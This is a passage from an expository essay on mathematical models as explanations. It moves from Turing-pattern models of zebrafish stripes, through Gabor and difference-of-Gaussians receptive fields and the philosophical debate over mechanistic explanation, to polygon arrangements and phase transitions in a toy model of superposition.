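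In *Interactions with Iridophores and the Tissue Environment Required for Patterning Melanophores and Xanthophores during Zebrafish Adult Pigment Stripe Formation*, Patterson and Parichy (2013) selectively killed iridophores by giving them a bacterial enzyme that turns a drug into a poison. Where these cells died, black stripes broke or narrowed, and melanophores moved into areas the iridophores had occupied.

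Much of the disagreement is about which part of the fish is being explained. Two cell types are enough to make stripes on the fins, but regular stripes on the body need all three, so the network that Nakamasu and colleagues worked out is incomplete for the body.

### One curve, many mechanisms

The laser experiments produce a rough curve that gives the effect of one cell on another at each distance. Kondo (2017), in *An updated kernel-based Turing model for studying the mechanisms of biological pattern formation*, builds a model from this curve alone, which he calls the kernel. Let u be some activity of a cell, such as how much of a substance it makes. In slightly simplified notation,

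∂u/∂t = S − d·u,

where d is the rate of decay and S is the stimulation the cell receives. To find S, the model multiplies the activity of every surrounding cell by the kernel's value K(x) at that cell's distance x, and adds the results. It also keeps S between zero and an upper limit. The kernel is the sum of two bell-shaped curves,

K(x) = A(x) + I(x),

with A positive for activation and I negative for inhibition. No term specifies whether a chemical, a protrusion or a mechanical force carries the effect.

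In one of Kondo's examples, the kernel combines an activation curve 1.8 cells wide with a weaker inhibition curve 5.8 cells wide. The two almost cancel when added up over the whole surface. Cells within about four cells of one another then activate each other, those farther apart inhibit each other, and the wave that grows fastest is about 16 cells long. But a kernel with widths of 3 and 4.3 cells, balanced in the same way, also favours waves of about 16 cells, even though cells now activate each other up to five cells apart, so we cannot tell from a photograph of stripes 16 cells apart which kernel produced them.

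The type of pattern depends on the balance between activation and inhibition. When Kondo weakened the activation in this example by 8%, the stripes became spots, and when he strengthened it by 14%, they became a network. Near an even balance, he obtained stripes from every kernel shape he tried, including rectangular and zigzag ones. He also got a regular pattern after reversing the signs, so that nearby cells inhibited and distant ones activated. The stripes alone therefore don't establish short-range activation and long-range inhibition, and the evidence for that mechanism has to come from ablation.

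Even a perfectly measured kernel would fit many systems of molecules and cells. Kondo uses this to explain why the 2009 simulation made correct predictions even though it assumed the wrong signals. The protrusions in real fish have the same short-range and long-range effects as the simulation's imaginary chemicals, so the real and simulated stripes behaved alike.

One successful prediction was also at this abstract level. In several different reaction-diffusion models, a gradual change from light spots on a dark background to dark spots on a light one passes through a maze pattern. Miyazawa and colleagues therefore predicted that crossing a white-spotted fish with a black-spotted one would give maze-patterned offspring. Kondo and colleagues report that all the hybrids of white-spotted char and black-spotted trout had such patterns. This is good evidence for the general theory, but it can't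 favour one of the models over another, because the maze appears in all of them.

### Perturbations that separate the models

Volkening and Sandstede (2018), in *Iridophores as a source of robustness in zebrafish stripes and variability in Danio patterns*, simulate individual cells of all three types. When they clear a patch of cells, stripes of normal width grow back in disorder, as in the real fish. *A quantitative modelling approach to zebrafish pigment pattern formation* (2020) describes another cell-by-cell model, in which a maze grows back over 21 simulated days. The regrowth experiment ruled out a fixed map, but it doesn't help to choose between these two models. Volkening and Sandstede describe such tests as "retrodictive rather than predictive", since the modellers already knew the result.

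A working simulation also doesn't show that the fish needs every process in it. *Pigment cell movement is not required for generation of Turing patterns in zebrafish skin* (Bullara and De Decker, 2015) presents a model that produces patterns with cells that cannot move, although real pigment cells do. The model shows that cell birth and death could be enough to make the patterns. Testing whether they are enough in the fish would require stopping the movement in living skin.

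A useful perturbation changes something that only one of the rival mechanisms relies on. Periodic patterns can also arise when cells pull on the material around them, without a chemical pattern to guide them. *Periodic pattern formation during embryonic development* (2024) suggests altering the stiffness of the tissue. If the pattern stays the same, mechanical forces are probably not responsible for it. Removing a stripe would be a weaker test, because a mechanical system with a preferred spacing might also fill the gap.

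Experiments on the ridges on the roof of a mouse's mouth show how far chemical perturbations can narrow the possible mechanisms. The ridges first appear as stripes of cells that express the gene *Shh*. In *Perturbation analysis of a multi-morphogen Turing reaction-diffusion stripe patterning system*, Economou, Monk and Green (2020) cultured pieces of embryonic palate for 24 hours and used drugs to block one of four signalling pathways in each. None of the drugs changed the spacing of the stripes. Blocking the hedgehog or BMP pathway made the stripes broader and stronger, blocking Wnt made them narrower and weaker, and blocking FGF made them broader but weaker.

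One classical two-substance model could explain the hedgehog and Wnt results, and another could explain the hedgehog and BMP results. But no network of all three pathways could be read as both models at once, so the textbook pair of activator and inhibitor was too simple. The researchers then listed 39,755 minimal networks with five components, counting FGF twice because it acts differently in two layers of tissue. Only 3,945 agreed with the drug experiments, and only 154 of those, about 0.4% of the original list, also matched the order in which the pathways' own stripes appeared.

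That is a large reduction, but every network on the list was a reaction-diffusion network, so the experiments eliminated some of them without testing reaction-diffusion theory against mechanical alternatives. Separate evidence for self-organisation came from the group's earlier finding that ridge stripes fork when a neighbouring stripe is removed.

The response of mouse digits to missing genes fits a wave more directly. Lacalli reports that embryos without the gene *Gli3* form an expanded fan of digits, and that the number of digits rises further when certain *Hox* genes are also missing. If each digit had its own switch, the embryo would more naturally lose particular digits, as the fly loses particular stripes.

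### What Turing got right

Lacalli argues that it "does not matter" that cells take the place of diffusing chemicals in fish, since the aim is to validate the theory for a whole class of processes. Kondo, however, considers it contradictory to use a diffusion model for a system whose signals don't diffuse.

It is reasonable to say that the fish "vindicates Turing" on the principle that stripes arise because pigment cells reinforce their own kind nearby and suppress it farther away. Researchers have measured those effects, and altering the cells changes the pattern as Turing's account predicts. But as a description of what happens in the skin, his reaction-diffusion equations are wrong about both the parts and what they do, because they describe two chemicals that react and diffuse. They would mislead anyone who wanted to block the long-range signal.

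The starting conditions also differ from Turing's, because the zebrafish's first stripes follow a landmark instead of growing out of random differences. Frohnhöfer and colleagues conclude that the iridophores along the myoseptum set the stripes' direction, and that self-organisation then continues the pattern. This probably explains why stripes that regrow in older fish keep their spacing but lose their direction.

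Other fish seem to combine landmarks and self-organisation in different proportions. *Color patterns as a model for connecting developmental mechanisms to phenotypic evolution* (2026) contrasts cichlids and angelfish, which have many evenly spaced bars in varying positions, with clownfish, which have a few bars that line up with parts of the body. In clownfish mutants with faulty communication between cells, the bars are misshapen but stay in place and match on both flanks. Interactions between cells apparently shape the edges of the bars, while other signals determine where the bars go.

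## Formulas for visual receptive fields: the case over which philosophers divide

Kondo's kernel for fish skin, with activation nearby and inhibition farther away, has almost the same shape as a curve that vision scientists have fitted to nerve cells in the eye since the 1960s. A related formula fits cells in the brain's visual cortex. Neither formula has a term for a particular cell, connection or chemical, and philosophers of science disagree about whether such formulas explain anything. Many neural networks trained on photographs learn features of the same shape as those in the cortex, which makes them relevant to the dispute.

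### The two formulas

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene in which light changes the neuron's firing rate. Sinauer's *Ganglion Receptive Fields*, an online exercise for students, simulates the usual way to map one. The experimenter shines a spot of light at different places on the retina and records how fast the cell fires at each place.

Ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain, have round receptive fields. In many of them, a spot in the centre raises the firing rate and a spot in the surrounding ring lowers it. The course notes *NPB 163/PSC 128* treat the map as a set of weights. The cell multiplies the light at each point by the weight there and adds the results, much as a linear probe does with the numbers in an activation. A widely used formula for these weights is the difference of two Gaussians, or bell curves:

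w(r) = A_c exp(−r²/2σ_c²) − A_s exp(−r²/2σ_s²).

Here r is the distance from the middle of the field. A_c and σ_c are the height and width of the excitation, and A_s and σ_s are those of the inhibition, which is lower and wider. Suppose the excitation has height 10 and width 1, and the inhibition has height 1 and width 3. The weight is then 9 in the middle, reaches zero about 2.3 units out, and is −0.5 at 3 units. Uniform light over the whole field produces only a tenth of the response that the excitation alone would give, because the inhibition covers a much larger area. The cell therefore responds strongly to local contrast and only weakly to overall brightness.

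The formula suggests a mechanism with two opposed inputs. Hanover College's *X vs. Y cell properties* explains that in the model of the physiologists Christina Enroth-Cugell and John Robson, every point in the field supplies both excitation and inhibition. But the same course notes give a second formula, proposed by David Marr and Ellen Hildreth, that captures the same "Mexican hat" shape reasonably well. It is the second derivative of a single Gaussian, with no separate terms for excitation and inhibition. The shape of the field therefore can't establish that the cell has two opposed inputs.

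Experiments on the retina's wiring can establish the mechanism, and they have found parts that neither formula includes. Demb, Haarsma and colleagues (1999), in *Functional Circuitry of the Retinal Ganglion Cell's Nonlinear Receptive Field*, studied a further receptive field that many ganglion cells have beyond the centre and surround. It adds up signals from many small subunits, each of which passes on only changes in one direction. Tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve impulses, eliminated the responses to stimuli millimetres away, so a neuron that fires impulses must relay them, and the difference of Gaussians has no term for that neuron.

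In the primary visual cortex, the cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel called simple cells have elongated fields, with parallel bands of excitation and inhibition. The Gabor function fits these fields fairly accurately. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, gives a version that we can write, slightly simplified, as

g(x, y) = K exp[−½(x²/a² + y²/b²)] cos[2π(Ux + Vy) + P].

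K sets the overall strength. The exponential is a Gaussian that confines the field to a patch, and a and b set the patch's width and length. The cosine is a wave that produces the bands. U and V set the spacing and direction of the bands, and P shifts them within the patch.

For example, let K = 1, a = 2, b = 4, U = 0.25, and V = P = 0. The weight is 1 at the centre, −0.61 two units to either side, and 0.14 four units away. A bright vertical bar on a dark background excites this cell strongly. If P is a quarter turn instead, light on one side of the midline excites the cell and light on the other side inhibits it, so the cell responds best to an edge.

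The formula has nine adjustable numbers, including those for the position of the patch and the tilt of the Gaussian, while a field mapped at 16 by 16 points has 256 weights. The formula is therefore far less flexible than the month probes, which could put almost any twelve points on a circle, so a close fit reveals a regularity in the cells.

### The mechanist position

Some philosophers hold that even a very accurate fit of this kind describes the phenomenon without explaining it. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model is explanatory only if its variables plausibly correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between those variables plausibly correspond to causal relations between the components. The difference of Gaussians is one of the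 examples they examine.

*Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (Kaplan, 2011) treats the same requirement as a matter of degree. A model explains to the extent that it describes the mechanism, and it may leave out details that are unknown or would take too much computation to include. Kaplan regards the difference of Gaussians as an accurate summary of the retina's responses that becomes explanatory only when researchers add the circuits that produce those responses.

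The fruit fly shows why one might want such a condition. Turing's equations fit its stripes, but one of their two variables, the long-range inhibitor, had no known counterpart in the embryo. The fish better suits the version of the condition that allows degrees, because the equations describe the effects between its cells roughly correctly and are wrong only about the signals.

In *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Ross attributes to Kaplan and Craver a further, separate claim that the more relevant detail a model includes, the better it explains. Ross disputes both this claim and the mapping condition.

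### Explaining by efficiency

Chirimuuta accepts that nothing in the Gabor formula refers to a part of a neuron or circuit, but argues that the formula can still help to explain why simple cells have receptive fields of this shape and not some other. A list of a cell's inputs explains only how the cell comes to respond as it does.

John Daugman proposed an answer in 1985, which starts from a trade-off. A cell that samples a very small patch can signal where a pattern is, but not how closely its stripes are spaced, because too few stripes fit into the patch. A cell that samples a large patch can signal the spacing but not the exact position. Let Δx be the spread of the field in space, and Δf the spread of stripe frequencies (stripes per unit of distance) to which the cell responds. Then

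Δx · Δf ≥ 1/(4π),

so halving the spread in space at least doubles the smallest possible spread in frequency. The Gabor function reaches this limit. Strictly, only its complex form does, which combines a cosine wave with a sine wave, and the formula for a single simple cell contains only one of them. On Daugman's account, simple cells have roughly this shape because it is an efficient way to encode position and spacing together.

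The account also implies that if the cortex had no use for information about spacing, we should expect fields that minimise uncertainty about position alone. Chirimuuta follows the philosopher James Woodward in treating answers to such what-if questions as a sign of real explanation. But the account does not specify whether evolution, development or recent experience made the cells efficient. Lacalli's appeal to natural selection in the fly likewise does not explain how an embryo makes its stripes.

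Chirimuuta's other main example is normalisation, in which the activity of a population of neurons reduces each neuron's response. Matteo Carandini and David Heeger reviewed evidence for it in many brain areas, and argued that different circuits probably carry it out in different places. If they are right, no single circuit can explain why normalisation is so common. A shared benefit could explain it, and simulations suggest that normalisation makes the signals of different neurons less redundant.

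Some mechanists reply that they can accept all this. Wajnerman Paz (2017), in *A mechanistic perspective on canonical neural computation*, argues that researchers mostly interpret these models as very abstract descriptions of mechanisms. A review by Brun and others, *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, takes a middle position: many computational explanations, but not all, meet the same criteria as causal ones.

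A more practical problem with efficiency arguments is that many shapes are optimal by some criterion. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014) say that a precise claim of optimality has to specify the range of possible codes, the noise that coding adds, the signals that occur in nature and how often, and the resources needed to build and run the system. Daugman's trade-off leaves out the last three. It shows that the Gabor function is efficient in one respect, but not that this kind of efficiency shaped the cortex.

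An experiment that changed the signals or the task could help to show whether efficiency explains the Gabor shape of receptive fields. Chirimuuta cites work by Wainwright and colleagues on how early vision removes redundancy, a process that depends on the statistics of images and can change quickly as cells adapt. This work is good evidence for the efficiency account of normalisation, but much weaker evidence for the efficiency account of the Gabor shape.

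Chirimuuta's later book, *The Brain Abstracted*, is more cautious about what such models reveal. According to the commentary *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, the book treats them as analogies for brain function. The commentator objects that a computational model can simplify the brain and still be more than an analogy.

### Topological explanation and its third condition

A third group of philosophers holds that a system's abstract structure can explain its behaviour without any account of causes. Topology studies properties that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of holes in a shape, and philosophers also apply the word to patterns of connection in a network. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, applies four conditions from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. The fact that a is F explains topologically why b is G if and only if:

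- a has the topological property F;
- b has the empirical property G;
- if a had had a different topological property, b would have had a different empirical property;
- the fact that a is F answers the question of why b is G.

Rabiza illustrates the conditions with a small classifier that the researcher Christopher Olah described. Its inputs are points on a line. Class A lies in the middle, between −1/3 and 1/3, and class B lies on both sides, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. If the network has a single hidden unit whose output rises with the input, the outputs for class A fall between those for the two halves of class B, so no single threshold separates the classes. With two hidden units, the first can switch on above −1/2 and the second above 1/2. A point then belongs to class A if it switches on only the first.

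Here the number of hidden units explains the failure, and a proof shows that the result would be different with two units. This explanation doesn't require tracing a signal through the network.

This position doesn't ask for parts or causes, but a geometric fit alone still fails its third condition. A falling barometer reliably accompanies a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. Similarly, Rabiza argues, a correlation between a network's shape and its performance can meet the first two conditions and still explain nothing. The third condition requires showing that a different shape would have led to a different result. An intervention is the best way to show this, though Rabiza also accepts mathematical proof, simulation and converging evidence. A bare fit supplies none of these, whether the fit is a circle of months or a Gabor function.

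Most of the neural-network studies that Rabiza reviews do not meet this standard. In one of them, Corneanu and colleagues built a graph from correlations between the activations of a network's units and measured the holes in it. They used these holes to predict the network's accuracy on new images, without using any test images, with an error between 4.6% and 8.45%. But they did not alter the holes to see whether accuracy changed. Rabiza calls such cases "candidate explanations".

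### What counts as mechanistic in interpretability

Researchers who study neural networks have proposed a definition closer to Kaplan and Craver's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to be:

- model-level, so that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as tools or prompting methods;
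- ontic, so that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions;
- causal-mechanistic, so that it follows the process step by step from cause to effect without gaps;
- falsifiable, so that evidence could show it to be wrong.

They contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with those that cite a statistical association or a purpose. Daugman explains the Gabor shape by its purpose, so a similar account of a network's features would not count as mechanistic interpretability, however useful it was. Topological explanations would not count either, at least when they rest on a mathematical constraint and don't trace a process.

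Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own over some range of inputs. Explanatory faithfulness is a much stricter test, but it may not be enough on its own. The two daylight networks described earlier compute the answer differently, yet an account that covered only the circle and the output would match both equally well on ordinary inputs.

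### Gabor-like filters in trained networks

Learned features offer a test of these positions, because researchers know exactly which data and which objective produced them. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to represent small patches of natural photographs with as little activity as possible. This method is called sparse coding. Rozell, in *Dimensionality reduction and efficient coding*, gives its objective, which training makes as small as possible:

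E = ½‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ C(aᵢ).

I is the image patch, written as a list of pixel values. Each φᵢ is a feature, itself a small image, and aᵢ is the amount of that feature in the patch. The first term measures how badly the weighted sum of features reproduces the patch. C(aᵢ) is a penalty for using a feature, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose the penalty on each amount aᵢ is λ times its size, and two sets of features can both reproduce a patch perfectly. Within each set, the features are at right angles to one another. The first set needs one feature with amount 2, for a penalty of 2λ. The second needs four features with amount 1 each, for a penalty of 4λ. Training therefore favours features that can account for a typical patch almost alone.

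The procedure starts with arbitrary features. For each patch it finds the amounts that minimise E, then changes the features slightly to reduce the remaining error. After many rounds on natural photographs, most features become small, oriented patterns of light and dark bands that closely resemble Gabor functions. The objective contains nothing about edges, orientation or the visual cortex.

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds features whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible, so that knowing one output reveals little about the others. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reported in 1997 that ICA also yields edge filters when applied to natural scenes. Image classifiers are trained for a quite different objective, naming what a picture shows, but many also learn edge detectors in their first layer.

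| System | What training rewards | How the trained system finds the strength of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Reproducing patches with little activity | It searches for the combination of amounts that minimises E |
| ICA | Statistically independent outputs | It computes one weighted sum of the pixels |
| Image classifier | Correct labels | It computes a weighted sum at each position, then applies a nonlinear function |

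The convergence of sparse coding, ICA and classifiers on similar features is evidence about how those features form. Rozell notes that sparse coding and ICA are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Their agreement with classifiers is stronger evidence. All three share training images full of edges and features that combine neighbouring pixels. The most likely explanation is that regularities in the images account for much of the similarity and that many training objectives can capture them, much as different language models learn similar features for numbers. If so, retraining on images with the same brightness and contrast but no edges should make the Gabor-like features disappear.

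Several objectives lead to Gabor-like features, so finding such features in an animal doesn't favour sparse coding over the others. To tell which objective the cortex follows, if it follows any, researchers need a property that differs between the objectives. One is the response to movement, since a code that predicts what will happen next responds differently to natural films than a code that keeps activity sparse.

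In 2007, Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer compared learned features with receptive fields from monkeys, in a comparison that Rozell reproduces. Earlier models had produced elongated fields but not the full range of shapes that animals have. A model that limited the number of active neurons, instead of their average activity, matched this range better. However, the comparison shows the monkeys' fields as Gabor fits, so it omits any irregularities that the formula misses.

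The convergence also does not settle how these systems compute. The same formula fits the patterns found in classifiers, sparse coding and the cortex, but we can read the operation directly from the fit only in the classifier. In a classifier's first layer, the Gabor-like pattern is the set of weights by which the network multiplies the pixels. A formula that fits the pattern therefore describes a real part and what it does, and comes close to meeting Kaplan and Craver's condition for that one layer. In sparse coding, the pattern is one of the features that are added together to rebuild the image. The amount of each feature also depends on which other features can account for the same pixels, so it cannot be calculated as a single weighted sum of the pixels. In the cortex, the pattern summarises the responses of a cell whose inputs pass through several earlier stages.

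Researchers have also tested whether the arrangement of a classifier's filters matters. Rickard Brüel Gabrielsson and Gunnar Carlsson found that first-layer filters across many networks form a loop, and that the angle of the edges they detect rotates gradually around it. Networks with a clearer loop tended to do better on new images. As Rabiza recounts, they then trained otherwise identical networks on handwritten digits, with first-layer filters that were fixed in an ideal loop, fixed at random values, or learned in training. On photographs of house numbers, the networks with the ideal loop were substantially more accurate than the other two kinds.

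This experiment goes well beyond a correlation, and Rabiza counts it among the clearest evidence from manipulation in this literature. It shows that supplying the loop can improve performance, but nobody removed the loop from a network that had already learned one. Unlike the ideal filters, the random ones neither formed a loop nor detected edges, so the benefit might come from having good edge detectors, whatever shape they make together. To separate these two explanations, one could keep the edge detectors but leave out a range of angles, which would break the loop.

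## D'Arcy Thompson's diagrams and the polygons of a small neural network

In 1917, the Scottish biologist D'Arcy Wentworth Thompson published *On Growth and Form*, in which he tried to explain the shapes of living things with mathematics and physics. The book includes diagrams that stretch the outline of one species into the outline of another. Thompson also made a series of claims that physical forces give living things their shapes. Readers often confuse the two, but the diagrams are geometric fits and the claims are about mechanisms, so support for one is not support for the other.

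Some interpretability researchers now use Thompson's terms for a very small neural network. During training, its features form squares and pentagons. The researchers call these polygons the network's forms, and the change from one to the next its growth. The network is simple enough for them to calculate which shapes are possible, which Thompson could rarely do for an animal.

### Stretching one species into another

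Thompson drew a square grid over the outline of a fish, then bent the grid until the outline matched a different species. Everything on the grid moves together, so one distortion accounts for differences in the head, body and fins. He did the same with crab shells, leaves and skulls.

Wolfram (2017), in *Are All Fish the Same Shape if You Stretch Them?*, doubts that matching two shapes by stretching one tells us much if the stretching is unlimited. A grid that bends freely can turn almost any outline into almost any other. A match tells us more if it needs only a simple distortion, because many measurements must then differ in a coordinated way.

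Thompson expected that anyone who had found the right distortion could fairly easily work out the direction and size of the force behind it. Later biologists have disagreed about what, if anything, the diagrams reveal about causes. One objection is that no force ever turned an adult of one species into an adult of another. Each animal develops from an egg, and evolution alters that development over many generations, but the diagrams compare only the adults.

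Thompson's crab diagrams show how a smooth fit can mislead. He distorted the shell of one genus, *Geryon*, into the shells of five others. One of the five, *Paralomis*, is not closely related to the rest and came to resemble them through convergent evolution. Scholtz and colleagues checked the drawings in 2020 and found that most of the distortions oversimplified the real differences and some were seriously misleading.

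Biologists accept that body parts often change together, and they can now test whether a given pattern of growth would produce one of Thompson's distortions. Thompson related a narrow leaf, an oval leaf and a heart-shaped leaf by supposing that growth runs across a set of lines radiating from the leaf's base. Plant biologists simulated this rule on the narrow leaf and obtained close matches to the other two. They then simulated a possible mechanism for the rule, in which a substance spreading from the base sets the direction of growth. This version matched the heart-shaped leaf noticeably less well. The geometric rule's close fit therefore did not guarantee that a plausible mechanism for it would fit equally well.

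### Forces that shape living things

Thompson thought that many forms follow from the physics of tissue, and he doubted that natural selection was the most important explanation. Each of his claims about forces has to be judged separately. Wolfram finds it convincing that cells pack into hexagons as discs do when pressed together, and that sheep's horns and nautilus shells form logarithmic spirals. He is not convinced that leaves follow the trigonometric curves Thompson compared them to, or that jellyfish have the shape of ink drops in water.

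The way a shell grows helps to explain why a logarithmic spiral fits it. A logarithmic spiral has the equation r = ae^(kθ), so its distance from the centre grows by the same factor with every turn. A shell grows only at its open edge. If the animal always adds material in the same proportions, the shell gets larger without changing shape, and the result is this spiral.

Thompson deliberately left genes out because nobody in his time knew how they could affect shape. Biologists have since added genes to the explanation while keeping the physics. In current accounts of plant growth, genes influence how fast and in which direction each small region of tissue would grow on its own. But the regions are attached to one another, and the mechanical forces between them determine how each one actually grows.

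In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah (2021) compares studying a network during training to developmental anatomy, but warns that such analogies are speculative. The small network with the polygons offers a chance to make the comparison precise.

### Six inputs in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced this network to study superposition, which is the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. Its output is

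f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights that compresses them, and Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, which expands them again. The numbers in b, called biases, shift each output up or down, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. Each input stands for one feature, and the inputs are sparse, which means that they are usually zero.

With six inputs and two dimensions, W consists of six arrows in a plane, one for each feature. Suppose feature i has the value x and the other five are zero. Output j is then ReLU(x W_i·W_j + b_j), where W_i·W_j is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the arrows are more than 90 degrees apart, the cosine is negative and ReLU outputs zero, as long as the bias is not positive. Arrows less than 90 degrees apart can interfere, which means that one feature produces a false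 signal for another.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated the best arrow lengths and biases for each regular polygon. We can use these values to work out what the network does when one represented feature has the value 1.

| Shape | Arrow length | Bias | Output for that feature | False output for each neighbour | Features left out | Average loss |
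|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.111 |
| Pentagon | 1.17 | −0.28 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.069 |
| Hexagon | 1.32 | −0.62 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.048 |

The loss is the squared error that the network is trained to reduce. The square reproduces four features perfectly and does not represent the other two. The pentagon also represents a fifth, but neighbouring features interfere. Its negative bias reduces this interference, and a feature with a value below two-thirds produces no false signal in its neighbours. The hexagon represents all six features, but with more interference.

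Elhage and colleagues explain the shapes by this trade-off. When a single feature has the value 1, and all features matter equally, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(W_i·W_j + b_j)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their arrows crowd together. "Toy Models of Superposition" compares this to the Thomson problem, which asks how repelling electric charges settle on a sphere. If all features are equally common and equally important, there is no reason to give one arrow more room than the rest, and evenly spaced arrangements do well.

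Elhage and colleagues tested this account of formation by changing the training data. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were rarely zero, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

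They then made one of the five features more or less common than the others. As it became more common, the other arrows moved away from it and the pentagon stretched. The others closed in as it became rarer, and when it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution changed abruptly to two pairs of opposite arrows, with the rare feature left out. Features that always occurred together tended to lie at right angles, or side by side where there was no room for that, while features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

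These experiments are much better evidence than the neatness of the pentagon, because the shape changed with the data as the trade-off predicts. But training in two dimensions often got stuck in a worse arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Their results are therefore more direct evidence of which shape is best for given data than of which shape a single training run will reach.

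### Polygons as critical points

Chen and colleagues studied a limiting case in which exactly one input is active at a time, with a value anywhere between 0 and 1. This let them write the average loss as an exact formula and look for its critical points, which are settings of the weights and biases where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. A critical point may be a local minimum or a saddle point, from which the loss decreases in some directions. Ordinary training changes the weights in proportion to the slope, so it slows down near both.

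They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, as long as the network has at least that many inputs. For larger numbers of inputs, they conjecture that a polygon with a corner for every input is a critical point if and only if the number of inputs is a multiple of four.

For six inputs and two dimensions, Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of critical points: one hexagon, two kinds of pentagon, and 15 variants of the square that differ in their biases. A feature that has no arrow may have a small positive bias, so that the network always outputs 1/12 for it, which slightly lowers the loss. A corner of the square may also be what they call dead, with such a large negative bias that its output never rises above zero.

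Because corners can be dead, the arrows alone don't determine what even this tiny network computes. If a square has four arrows of length 1 and biases of zero, changing the fourth bias to −2 leaves the arrows in place, but the network then reproduces three features instead of four, and the loss rises from 0.111 to 0.167. Ablation distinguishes the two networks, because removing the fourth arrow destroys the fourth output in the first network and changes nothing in the second.

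The proof shows that the polygons are critical points, but not that training visits them or that the catalogue is complete. To see what training does, Chen and colleagues ran ordinary training on 1,000 examples, starting the network close to a square so that it would pass through high-loss shapes. The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped suddenly. In one typical run, the network went from a square with a dead corner to one with four working corners, and then to a pentagon. Only about a quarter of 30 such runs made any step of this kind. In 400 separate runs with more varied starting points, the level stretches again lay mostly at the losses of the catalogued shapes.

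Elhage and colleagues had already seen similar jumps in larger toy networks, where features suddenly moved from one arrangement to another as the loss dropped. They suspect that the smooth fall of the loss in large models consists of many small jumps like these, but their experiments don't test this.

### From pentagon to hexagon

The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon, but singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, predicts that the better choice depends on the amount of data. The theory uses Bayesian statistics to give each possible setting of the weights and biases a probability according to how well that setting fits n training examples, rather than following one network through training.

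Each polygon is surrounded by a region of similar settings. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total probability, leaving out a constant that is the same for all regions, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. When n is large,

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c.

L is the loss at the polygon, and log is the natural logarithm. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the network's parameters must be set to keep the loss that low. In simple cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small change affects the loss.

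The network has 18 adjustable numbers, two for each arrow and one for each bias. Rotating the whole hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, but moving in any of the other 17 directions changes it, so λ is half of 17, or 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without affecting the loss. This leaves 14 directions that change the loss, so λ is 7. The pentagon is less accurate than the hexagon, but more settings of the 18 numbers produce it.

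The last term, c, includes everything that does not grow with n. Chen and colleagues estimate it from the probabilities they assigned to the weights before seeing any data. Those probabilities are higher for small weights, and the hexagon has more and longer arrows, so its c is larger.

| Shape | L | λ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62417 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.37767 |

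Subtracting the pentagon's free energy from the hexagon's gives

−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535.

At 500 examples this is about 1.8, so the pentagon is roughly six times as probable as the hexagon. At 700 examples it is about −1.8, and the odds are reversed. The two shapes are equally probable at about 601 examples.

Chen and colleagues then checked the prediction by drawing random settings according to their probabilities, using ten datasets for each value of n. They sorted the samples by number of corners and number of positive biases, and inspected some to make sure they were close to the catalogued shapes. The most common shape changed from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 examples.

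That is a success for the theory, because nothing in the formula came from fitting the samples. But the match may be so close partly by luck. Without the c terms, the predicted change would come at about 445 examples, and Chen and colleagues say that these terms are not well understood. The pentagon's value is also only a minimum, because the bias of its unused feature can be any negative number. A larger value would move the predicted change to fewer examples, away from the sampling result.

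Below about 400 examples, many samples lie between shapes and are hard to classify. At 4,000, the sampling procedure mostly stays near the shape where it started, so the count for each shape no longer reflects its probability. In a network with five inputs, the theory and the samples also agreed on a change from square to pentagon.

### Whether training follows the same steps

The change from pentagon to hexagon happens as the number of examples grows. Ordinary training uses a fixed set of examples and changes one network step by step, so the two processes need not be connected. Chen and colleagues propose that they are. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that whenever training moves from one critical point to another, the Bayesian probabilities also shift between the same two shapes at some number of examples.

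The converse of the hypothesis does not hold. With 1,000 examples the hexagon is clearly more probable than the pentagon, yet Chen and colleagues never saw training turn a pentagon into a hexagon. They suggest that a region of high loss may separate the two shapes, or that the change is possible but very unlikely at any given moment. Elhage and colleagues also note that their networks do not arrange six independent features as a hexagon, although their data, unlike Chen's, allowed several features to be active at once.

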